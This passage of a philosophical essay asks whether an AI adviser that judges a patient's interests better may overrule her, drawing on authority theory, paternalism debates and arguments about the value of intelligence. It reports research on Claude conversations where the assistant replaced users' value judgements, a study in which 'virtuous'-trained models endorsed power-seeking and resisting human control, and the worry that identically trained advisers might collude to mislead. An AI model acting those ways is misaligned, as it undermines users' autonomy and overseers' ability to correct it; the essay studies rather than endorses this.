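A rival adviser can help with this, particularly if it gains by exposing the first adviser's errors and omissions. The teacher may not be able to find the flaw in a clever argument herself, but she may well understand it when someone points it out. Similarly, the weak draughts player in Plato's *Republic* would have had less to fear from a better opponent if another strong player had been advising him.

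But the rivals must be independent. If two advisers independently mislead their clients on 10 percent of questions each, they will both mislead the teacher on only about 1 percent. If the same company trained both the same way, they might mislead her on the same 10 percent, and their agreement would give her no further evidence. They might also work together to mislead her. An oncologist from another hospital would be a better check than a second copy of the same program, even if the oncologist was less intelligent than the program.

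These checks work best on questions that come up often and whose answers soon become clear. The teacher could find out within days whether the adviser was right about a pill for nausea, but an adviser that meant to mislead her about chemotherapy would have good reason to be honest about the pill. Danaher notes a similar difficulty with the benefits a superintelligence might bring. People can tell that they are enjoying something now, but they can't tell from this whether it will be good for them in the long run.

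## Does judging better give an agent the right to decide?

Suppose the music teacher's adviser has passed every check. It judges her interests more accurately than she does, tells her honestly what it thinks, and wants her life to go well. It says chemotherapy would be better for her, but she still refuses. Proof that the adviser is right would give her a reason to change her mind, but whether it would also give the hospital a right to treat her against her will is a question about authority.

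The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls the step from "I know what should be done" to "I should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others which laws would be good. But the argument also needs a premise that connects their knowledge with a right to give orders, and the premise that whoever knows best may rule is hard to accept. Suppose the pope has direct access to God's will. Catholics would then know better than atheists how everyone should live, but it would not follow that they may force atheists to live that way.

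Estlund's own test is that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He gives no weight to objections from crazy or vicious people. Viehoff (2016) notes in *Authority and Expertise* that critics doubt anyone can draw a principled line between the objections that count and those that don't. Medicine is simpler, because Estlund thinks a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A merely competent surgeon may remove a patient's gallbladder if the patient agrees, and being brilliant wouldn't let the surgeon do it without that agreement.

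Estlund made the same objection to Bryan Caplan in a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound about whether economists should have more votes than other people. Caplan answered that majorities boss people around too. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us".

Caplan is right that numbers alone are a poor reason, but Estlund does not rely on them. Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone the same chance of influencing the result because nobody has any. He uses the jury as his model. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because the jailer privately thinks the jury made a mistake, but nobody would owe the verdict any respect if juries chose at random. So a procedure's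 accuracy can help give it authority without giving authority to whoever is most accurate.

The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin made a similar distinction in *What is Authority?* (1871). He deferred to the bootmaker about boots and to the engineer about railways, but he would not let either impose anything on him. He preferred to consult several experts, compare their opinions and choose for himself. He also imagined an academy of the greatest scientists making a society's laws purely out of love of truth. He thought this would be a monstrosity, partly because people would obey laws they did not understand. He expected the academy to become corrupt and keep people stupid so that they would go on needing it.

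Part of Bakunin's case depends on human limits. He thought nobody could master every science, so each person must lead on some subjects and follow on others. A superintelligence might master them all. But Bakunin also considered a universal genius, and said society would have to drive him out if he tried to impose his authority, because he would reduce everyone else to slavery and imbecility. Taking expert advice has not made people imbeciles, but Bakunin was worried about experts whom people could not refuse.

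### Raz's case for obeying someone who knows better

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the "service conception" of authority, on which knowing better can sometimes give someone authority. For example, a ship's captain might enter an unfamiliar harbour with a local pilot who picks the safe channel 95 percent of the time, while she would pick it 70 percent of the time. If she obeys him only when she agrees, she is acting on her own judgement and will still be right 70 percent of the time. To benefit from his knowledge, she has to follow his directions even when she would have steered differently. Raz therefore holds that an authority's directives replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on.

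Raz also limits when this can happen. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds the first three conditions below clearly present in Raz's account but is unsure whether Raz also needs the fourth. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, treats the fourth as part of the account and criticises it.

1. The person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority's directives than by trying to work out what to do herself.
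2. The authority bases its directives on those same reasons.
3. It is more important to get the matter right than for the person to decide it herself.
4. The person can form a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate.

An adviser who tells the teacher which nausea pill to take could easily meet all four conditions. The third is harder to meet for chemotherapy, because she might say that deciding how to spend what may be her last years matters more to her than getting the best possible result. Raz's account allows that answer, but showing that it is correct would require an argument from outside the account.

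The fourth condition also excludes many real experts. Viehoff argues that obeying an expert makes sense only as a remedy for a person's own unreliability, so it makes no sense if identifying the expert is as hard as answering the original question. Suppose the teacher chooses well 70 percent of the time on her own. A real expert would choose well for her 90 percent of the time, and a plausible impostor 40 percent. If she can tell them apart only 60 percent of the time, following the one she picks gives her 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 percent, the same as choosing for herself. Viehoff thinks citizens are usually in this position in politics, or else have reason to follow different experts, so that no expert gains authority over all of them.

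Some philosophers think that even an easily recognised expert would lack authority. Robert Paul Wolff makes the more radical objection that no authority is compatible with moral autonomy, which Gur (2024) sets against Raz's view in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. The captain is a difficult case for Wolff, since she herself judges that she should follow the pilot. Stephen Darwall objects more narrowly that Raz blurs the difference between expertise and authority. Someone might save much more for retirement by doing whatever a financial expert said, and be foolish not to, but the expert could hardly accuse them of disobedience. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's main condition cannot rule out a rational and expert dictator.

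These objections are convincing where the person could have taken the advice. Even if Raz is right, his conditions would give the teacher a duty to follow the adviser, but they would not automatically permit anyone to hold her down and treat her, since, as Viehoff says, whether someone may use force is a separate question.

Viehoff also distinguishes between having authority because of one's expertise and being appointed to an office because of it. If a stroke left the teacher unable to decide, her legal surrogate would decide for her, even if someone else were a better judge of her wishes. But if the adviser predicted patients' wishes better than relatives did, that would be a good reason for her to name it as her surrogate while she still could, or for a court to consult it.

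### Objections to paternalism, and how a paternalist can answer

The most common objection to treating the teacher by force is that it would violate her autonomy. Her body and remaining years are hers to direct, and overruling her treats her as a child. A paternalist such as Conly can reply that letting someone defeat her own aims through a mistake is not very respectful either. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed paternalism, would have let a passer-by pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because he did not want to fall into the river. The teacher's refusal would resemble the man's step onto the bridge if she had misread "one in three" as "certain", but she understands the figures, and doctors would have had time to correct such a mistake.

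A bolder paternalist could argue that treatment protects autonomy, because for every 100 patients like her, the drugs would leave 15 more alive and able to make choices after five years. But by the same reasoning, the hospital could forbid her to smoke, ride a motorcycle or visit a country with malaria. She would live longer, but other people could keep overruling her choices for the same reason.

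People also value choosing for themselves. Scanlon observes that a man may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would make a better choice. And if committing to something helps make it good for a person, a course of action may be worth less to her when others impose it than when she chooses it freely.

The paternalist has a strong reply to this objection. If choosing for herself is part of what is good for her, a perfect judge of her interests will already have counted it. Suppose being overruled would reduce her well-being by 4 units. The adviser should then leave her alone if the drugs themselves would add 3 units, but not if they would add 10. So the value of choosing makes justified interference rarer without ruling it out. Anyone who thinks forcing the drugs on her would be wrong even if she gained 6 units overall has to appeal to her right to decide,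 which is the objection from autonomy again.

The remaining objection is that people lose their judgement if they do not use it. Mill compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, warns that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to AI systems may lose the ability to notice when a system is wrong.

A paternalist could reply that losing a skill is not always bad. Few sailors now navigate by the stars, and most are no worse off. A paternalist could also interfere only in rare, irreversible decisions and leave people to practise on the rest, since people can learn little from a fatal mistake. This is a fair reply about chemotherapy, which the teacher may face only once, but it is less convincing about an adviser that steps in every day. The teacher needs her judgement to tell a good adviser from a bad one,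 and to notice what matters to her so she can tell the adviser. If she lost that skill, the adviser could become less accurate, and she would be less able to detect this.

### Replacing, weighing or heeding

Most people who consult a better judge are never forced to follow the advice. They have to decide what to do with it, and philosophers have proposed at least three rules for deciding.

One rule is to replace your own view with the expert's. The argument is the same as for deferring to a captain. If someone reliably does better than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. Lange rejects this rule for AI. An AI system may have missed something that the user knows, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it has missed nothing. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis gives up an understanding of the case.

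Lange's alternative is to weigh the AI system's output as one piece of evidence among others. On this "total evidence view", users should defer to a system of proven reliability unless they have one of four grounds for holding back:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
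- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, although some medical imaging systems come close. When a system meets it and none of the four grounds applies, under Lange's rule the user should defer, so in easy cases the rule gives much the same result as replacement.

Philosophers influenced by Aristotle have proposed heeding a superintelligence instead. A person who heeds it works through the question herself, studies its answer and reasoning, and compares them with her own before deciding. She gives its view more weight where it is clearly the better judge. Critics object that her own reasoning is wasted effort if the superintelligence is right anyway. But people solve crosswords even though the answers are printed at the back, and someone who thinks reasoning is part of a good life will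 not regard the effort as wasted.

The teacher's choice shows how the rules differ. Before consulting the adviser, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that chemotherapy would leave her better off. The adviser, which is right about such questions 90 percent of the time, says that it would.

If she replaces her view with the adviser's, she becomes 90 percent confident that the drugs are better for her. If she weighs it as independent evidence, her odds that they are better rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which makes her about 79 percent confident. Both rules favour the drugs. But if the adviser is right only 70 percent of the time about choices that depend on a person's ends, replacement makes her 70 percent confident and weighing makes her 50 percent confident, so only replacement still favours the drugs.

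The figure she should trust depends on what the adviser already knows. If it fully accounted for everything behind her initial doubt, weighing that doubt again would count it twice, and replacement would be more accurate. If it never learned how much the cello matters to her, she has Lange's fourth ground for holding back. She could then tell the adviser about the cello and ask again.

Heeding the adviser might change the patient's options as well as the odds. In going through its reasons, she might learn that it had assumed a full course of treatment. She could then ask about starting the drugs and stopping if her fingers began to go numb. If this kept most of the benefit, it might suit her better than either of the original options. But heeding takes time and ability. A patient with a burst appendix should let the surgeon operate right away, and a superintelligence's reasons might be too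 complicated for anyone to follow.

All three rules are about what to believe, so under any of them the teacher would still decide whether to accept the drugs.

### People who hand their judgement to an AI system

People can also give that decision away. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, to classify the conversations and estimate how often one could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. They call these outcomes "disempowerment".

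Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. If an AI system had 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 of them would carry a severe risk of replacing someone's value judgements.

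Many users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to do about a partner, and Claude sometimes called the partner toxic and told the user to leave. Others had Claude write their messages to lovers or relatives word for word. Some of them later regretted sending the messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. So the risk was highest on personal questions, where an outsider is least likely to know everything that matters.

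Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often than average when there were signs that they had actually adopted value judgements or taken actions that were not their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

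The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers identified those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Still, the high ratings suggest that training models only to please users in the moment could encourage users to hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

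Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. For example, a woman who asks Claude whether to leave a violent husband, and leaves because it says she should, has let Claude make a very important judgement for her and may be far better off.

### What developers want their models to do

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and includes human agency among its other values. The models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. This gives a model no right to overrule someone merely because it knows better. But "ordinarily" leaves some room for a model to conclude that an instruction does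 not reflect what the person values, as the machine in Milli and colleagues' simulations did.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to care about users' long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, the constitution says Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. By that standard, Claude could tell the teacher plainly that it thought she was making a mistake, but it should not try to trick her into accepting the drugs.

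In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems that actively help people flourish, rather than only avoiding harm. The group includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They recognise that this could become paternalism if a system had a hidden idea of the good life and nudged everyone towards it, so they would let users and communities choose the goals. One person might want a system that just follows instructions, while another might authorise a system to hold them to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition".

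Consent matters, but people can change their minds. Suppose the teacher had once told her adviser to put her long-term health first, whatever she said in a weak moment. When she refuses chemotherapy, the adviser has to decide whether this is a weak moment or she has changed her mind after careful thought. The arrangement won't protect her from temptation if she can cancel it whenever she likes, but if she can't, the adviser will be overruling her because of an instruction she no longer wants followed. For a decision as serious as chemotherapy, it seems safer to let her cancel.

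Others worry about giving a model good character and letting it act on its own judgement. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on three sets of principles. The "virtuous" set drew on Aristotle's account of a flourishing rational agent and promoted honesty and justice as well as autonomy and self-worth. The "subordinate" set drew on his account of the natural slave and required the model to accept goals that humans set for it. The third set contained general principles about being helpful and harmless.

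The more the researchers trained models to be virtuous, the more often the models endorsed or showed behaviour that would be dangerous in a superintelligence, such as seeking more power or resisting human control. The virtuous models were also especially good at refusing to help with ordinary wrongdoing, such as harassment or making weapons. Models trained to be subordinate showed the least dangerous independence but were the easiest for people to use for harm. Del Pinal and colleagues think this matters for Anthropic, which says in its constitution that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement.

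The result probably depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as virtue. They told the virtuous models to value their own autonomy, so the models' resistance to control is not surprising. Principles that gave more weight to humility might have produced different behaviour. The tests also concerned who should control the AI system, not who should control a patient's treatment. A good doctor may refuse to let a hospital manager dictate her medical opinion and still accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

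## Is more intelligence always better?

People who look forward to advisers far more intelligent than any human usually assume that more intelligence makes things go better. They value intelligence for what it produces, such as cures and inventions. In a 2014 article in The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They thought nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI magnified that intelligence, but they said ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They also warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks.

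Cave objects that for most of the past two thousand years, people would probably have thought the claim about civilisation plainly false. In the eighteenth century people prized hard work and thrift above all, and well into the nineteenth they gave moral virtues as much weight as intellectual ones. Even Francis Galton thought that great achievements took zeal and hard work as well as ability. Cave also cites the psychologist Ian Deary, who says intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, altruism and many other things people value. Cave concludes that the claim is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent.

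Past opinion can't settle what civilisation depends on, but the history of smallpox supports Cave's view. Discovering a vaccine took insight, but eradicating the disease also took a ten-year World Health Organization campaign, because vaccinators had to reach every country, including the poorest and worst run. And even if every benefit of civilisation required intelligence, more intelligence might not bring more benefits.

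### Better for whom?

"More intelligence is better" could mean that greater intelligence helps the person who has it, the people around that person, or the world as a whole, including people not yet born. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Greater intelligence can benefit some people and harm others. Suppose a drug makes a medical researcher much cleverer. She discovers a treatment that saves her own patients and later millions of others, but she becomes lonely because she now finds her friends' conversation tedious. A cleverer engineer might grow rich by inventing a machine that makes medicines cheap everywhere, but put most of his neighbours out of work. A cleverer fisherman might double his catch and teach his village to do the same. The village could prosper for thirty years while depleting the fish that a hundred other villages relied on.

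Some critics of raising everyone's intelligence think people benefit from being smarter only by getting ahead of others. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes one who asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. The critics are right about some benefits. If a university has 100 places and every applicant's exam score rises by ten marks, the same 100 people get in. But a better cancer treatment helps a patient just as much when other patients receive it too.

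Some benefits of greater intelligence grow as more people share them. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), takes this point from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. For example, understanding a statistical argument is more useful to someone whose colleagues understand it too. Fenton is replying to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who wrote that "your cognitive enhancement is likely to be bad news for others". She thinks critics too often count the benefits only for individuals and the risks only for society.

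### More intelligence without more moral concern

Cognitive enhancement means raising people's mental abilities, for example with drugs or genetic changes. Persson and Savulescu worry that it would increase people's power to do harm. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five steps of their 2008 argument:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
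2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single individuals to harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about a moral improvement that large, and nobody is likely to in the near future.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until there are effective means of moral enhancement.

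The argument holds even if intelligence doesn't make people worse. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly engineered virus if they could make one. If a thousand people chosen at random have the skill, the chance that at least one would release it is about 1 in 10,000. If scientific progress gives ten million people the skill, and the proportion willing to use it this way stays the same, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

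Harris, a bioethicist, calls the first step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes, and that people can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Giving polio vaccine on sugar lumps to 32 children takes little longer than the shootings did.

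Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that such rescues are possible only when many lives are already in danger and someone happens to be able to save them, but most people who drive through a city could kill several others on any day by steering into a crowd. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place and falls if someone removes one.

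Persson and Savulescu seem to be right that harming is easier than helping, but far more people try to help than to kill. If one killer could do a thousand times as much harm as one medical researcher does good, ten thousand researchers would still do enough good to outweigh it. This argument fails for what they call "ultimate harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Causing it once would also end the researchers' work, and no single good deed could guarantee that worthwhile life continues forever.

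Harris also argues that waiting for moral enhancement would lead to deaths every day, because cognitive enhancement could speed up the search for cures. Persson and Savulescu say they never proposed to wait. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not overall, and they want scientists to use cognitive enhancement in the search for moral enhancement. But they speculate that technological progress has been for the worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle its most dangerous products responsibly.

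Whether it is wise to enhance people's abilities depends partly on how much there is to gain. According to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2 percent chance of a small prize and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. She replies that the prize looks small only to people who are already healthy and comfortable. She also argues that refusing to enhance people's abilities could endanger humanity if it kept us from finding a solution to climate change in time.

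Harris thinks greater intelligence would itself make people more moral, because prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs that education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They therefore want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice directly, perhaps with drugs. But stronger feelings can also do harm. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) discusses experiments with the hormone oxytocin, which increases trust and generosity. People who had received it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group if that person was of a different race. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement must go together with moral reasoning.

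If scientists need to be cleverer to discover how to make people more moral, delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral enhancement too. To avoid this, Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), propose giving cognitive enhancement first, under regulation, to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once these researchers had found a safe method, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement too. A dangerous person might still join the research, but a regulator could watch a few hundred scientists more easily than a whole population.

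Greater machine intelligence may not help equally in every area. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy in the same way, because it can help both sides in a conflict. Unlike a cure for malaria, which has no human opponent, a better defence against propaganda has to contend with propaganda that AI may also have improved.

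### Why should the present level be the best one?

Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who oppose raising human intelligence are often just attached to the way things are. They describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and so did 58 percent of those with an unreliable one. In each group, fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

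Bostrom and Ord propose the "reversal test" to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences should consider whether lowering it would too. Most people would think so. Anyone who thinks both must believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one, which would be a remarkable coincidence without some explanation. If they can't give one, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect bias.

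Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations:

- **Evolution may already have found the best level.** They reply that our ancestors faced different conditions. A larger brain needed more food, which was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives go well.
- **The change itself might cost too much.** Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, for example. But they would bear that cost once, while the benefits would last.
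- **The risks might be too great.** Bostrom and Ord reply that greater intelligence could also protect people from pandemics and from dangers nobody has noticed yet.
- **Enhancement might replace people instead of benefiting them.** A very large change might turn someone into a different person. They answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

Persson and Savulescu's work suggests a better explanation than any of these. They argue that humanity cannot give up advanced technology, because billions of people depend on it for a decent standard of living. If people became less intelligent, they might be unable to maintain that technology or keep existing weapons safe, but if they became more intelligent, more of them could build new weapons. Both changes might therefore be for the worse, and this would not be a coincidence. This is a version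 of the argument from risk, so Bostrom and Ord could still reply that greater intelligence would prevent more disasters than it caused, though nobody has good estimates of either number.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a "double reversal test". They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists prevent any loss of intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than ever unless someone adds more poison. Adding it seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to raise it by the same amount if nobody had been poisoned.

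This is a good reply to people who worry only about the disruption of change, since here it would take effort to keep things as they are. But adding the poison may seem absurd partly because poisoning people is wrong, whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord mean to set that kind of objection aside, but readers may find that hard when they imagine the case.

### Very large increases

The reversal test is weaker against people who object only to very large increases, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. If we have reason to think the best level of intelligence is above the current one but don't know how far above, a small increase is unlikely to overshoot it, but a very large one easily could.

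The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes this kind of position in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what humans can now do. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but might not be for very different beings. Radically enhanced people could therefore lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile, even if they became better at almost everything. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts that greater abilities can produce better results but denies that they always make a person's life better.

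Suppose the music teacher became a thousand times more intelligent. She might solve problems in physics that no human had solved, but the change could still be bad for her. She might hear everything in a cello suite at once and never want to play it again, and her friends in the quartet might seem to her much as toddlers do to most adults.

Bostrom and Ord's comparison with children only partly answers Agar's objection, because a child grows into a life that parents and friends already share, while the first radically enhanced person would have nobody to share theirs. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a group of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The group could not have foreseen poetry or science, so we too may be unable to foresee what greater intelligence would bring. That is a reason not to dismiss the benefits, but it doesn't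 show that the change would have been good for the group's members, who might have lost everything they cared about. Agar's objection is less convincing if the enhanced person would keep most of their old attachments, but nobody knows whether they would.

Agar's argument is about becoming more intelligent, not about consulting something more intelligent. The teacher could ask a superintelligence about her treatment without becoming more intelligent herself, and she could still go to her quartet on Sunday.

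### When extra intelligence stops helping

Even where more intelligence does no harm, it may do little good. Amodei suggests asking how much difference a bit more of it would make to a particular task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He expects five things to limit what a highly intelligent AI system could do:

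- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a much more intelligent agent could do only slightly better.
- **Human constraints.** An AI system with good values would not break laws or harm people to get results, and people may be unwilling to change their habits.
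- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light.

Suppose it takes ten years to develop a cancer drug, four for design and analysis and six for waiting to see what happens in cells, animals and patients. Researchers who could think ten times as fast would finish in 6.4 years, saving 3.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would save less than five months more, because the waiting would still take six years.

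Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time. For example, researchers might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, which would shorten later trials. He also thinks the returns to intelligence are already high in parts of biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He believes a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

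When an adviser judges what is good for someone, data and human constraints matter most. The studies of surrogates and AI systems suggested that relevant information often helps the adviser more than extra intelligence does. Even a correct judgement about a treatment will not help the music teacher unless she agrees to it.

Too much intelligence may also make it harder to influence people. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers at multinational companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and their colleagues rated how often they behaved in ways typical of effective leaders, such as setting out a vision or planning strategy. After controlling for personality, age, sex, company and country, the study found that ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. This fitted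 Simonton's earlier theory that people think most highly of leaders about 1.2 standard deviations more intelligent than their group's average, because they find it hard to understand or identify with leaders who are much cleverer than they are.

The study measured what colleagues thought of the managers, not how well their decisions turned out. A brilliant manager might have the best plan and still get poor ratings because nobody could understand it. If Simonton is right, the problem is the gap in intelligence between leader and group, so the best IQ for a leader would be higher among physicists than among the general public. An adviser far more intelligent than the music teacher could also struggle to make itself understood, unless it was good at noticing when she was lost and finding a simpler way to explain.

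## Is intelligence good in itself?

Intelligence leads to cures and cheap medicines. Some philosophers think that intelligence, or something close to it, is also worth having for its own sake. People who agree may be more willing to trust a superior intellect, or even to make way for it.

The music teacher's rosin has instrumental value because it helps her bow grip the strings, and she would have no use for it otherwise. Her pleasure in playing seems to have intrinsic value, meaning value in itself, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with a series of questions. If you ask why it is good to help people in need, someone may say that helping meets their needs, which pleases them. If you then ask what is good about their being pleased, the person may say that it is simply good.

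A thing can also have conditional value, meaning it is good only if something else is true. Hurka mentions the view that pleasure is good only when the person who feels it is morally virtuous. On this view, a swindler's delight in a successful fraud adds nothing good to the world. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such value intrinsic, but Hurka points out that they can still agree about how good everything is.

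Being good in itself is also different from being good for someone. The encyclopedia gives the example of a healthy villain. His health is good for him, but someone could consistently think it bad in itself that such a man flourishes.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining that it exists completely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Rosin, for example, fails this test because it would be useless in a universe without bows or strings.

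### A theorem-prover in an empty universe

Imagine a universe that contains only a brilliant machine that proves theorems. Each day it finds a deeper result than the day before, but it feels nothing, and nobody will ever exist to read its proofs. Would this universe be any better than one that contained only a rock?

People who say yes could be valuing the machine's capacity, its activity or its results, and small changes to the example separate these. If the machine never starts, it has only the capacity to prove theorems. If it runs but erases each proof on finishing it, its activity leaves no lasting result. If it broke down long ago and left a billion pages of proofs, only the results remain. The unused capacity seems the hardest to care about, since a machine that never starts does no more than the rock.

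Many people will see no value in the other versions either, though Moore might have seen a little. He thought a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either, but he considered the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of someone enjoying it. A person who shares this intuition might find a trace of value in an elegant proof that nobody reads. But an unseen crystal, which isn't intelligent, might have just as much value.

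The test can also mislead because, as Moore recognised, a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose an evening's pleasure is worth 10 units on its own and understanding a piece of music without enjoying it is worth nothing, but the two together are worth 25. Taking away the understanding would then lose 15 units. So someone can think the theorem-prover worthless and still think that understanding makes a human life better in itself.

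### Capacity, activity or results?

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates applies a similar test to two kinds of life. He asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would accept a lifetime of the greatest pleasures with no intelligence, memory or true opinion. Protarchus says yes at first, but Socrates points out that he could not know he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures or expect future ones, and would be living the life of a mollusc. Protarchus doesn't want a life of complete knowledge and intelligence without pleasure or pain either. They agree that the best human life mixes the two. Socrates finally ranks the ingredients, with measure and proportion first, then intelligence, then the sciences and true opinions, and last the pure pleasures.

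So Plato values intelligence and the knowledge it yields, but as parts of a life that also contains pleasure. The theorem-prover's life is much like the one Protarchus turned down, although Socrates suggests that a life of pure thought might suit a god.

Aristotle placed the value of intelligence in its use. He observed in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that a man could have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would call him happy. He argued that the best activity is contemplation, by which he meant dwelling on truths one already grasps more than searching for new ones. His reasons were that people can keep it up longer than any other activity, that it needs little equipment, and that they love it for itself because nothing further comes of it. He added that contemplation must be what the gods do, since it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits.

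He was describing the best life for a human being, so his argument doesn't show that more contemplation makes a universe better. He also assumed that whoever contemplates is alive and enjoys it, but the theorem-prover isn't alive and doesn't enjoy contemplating.

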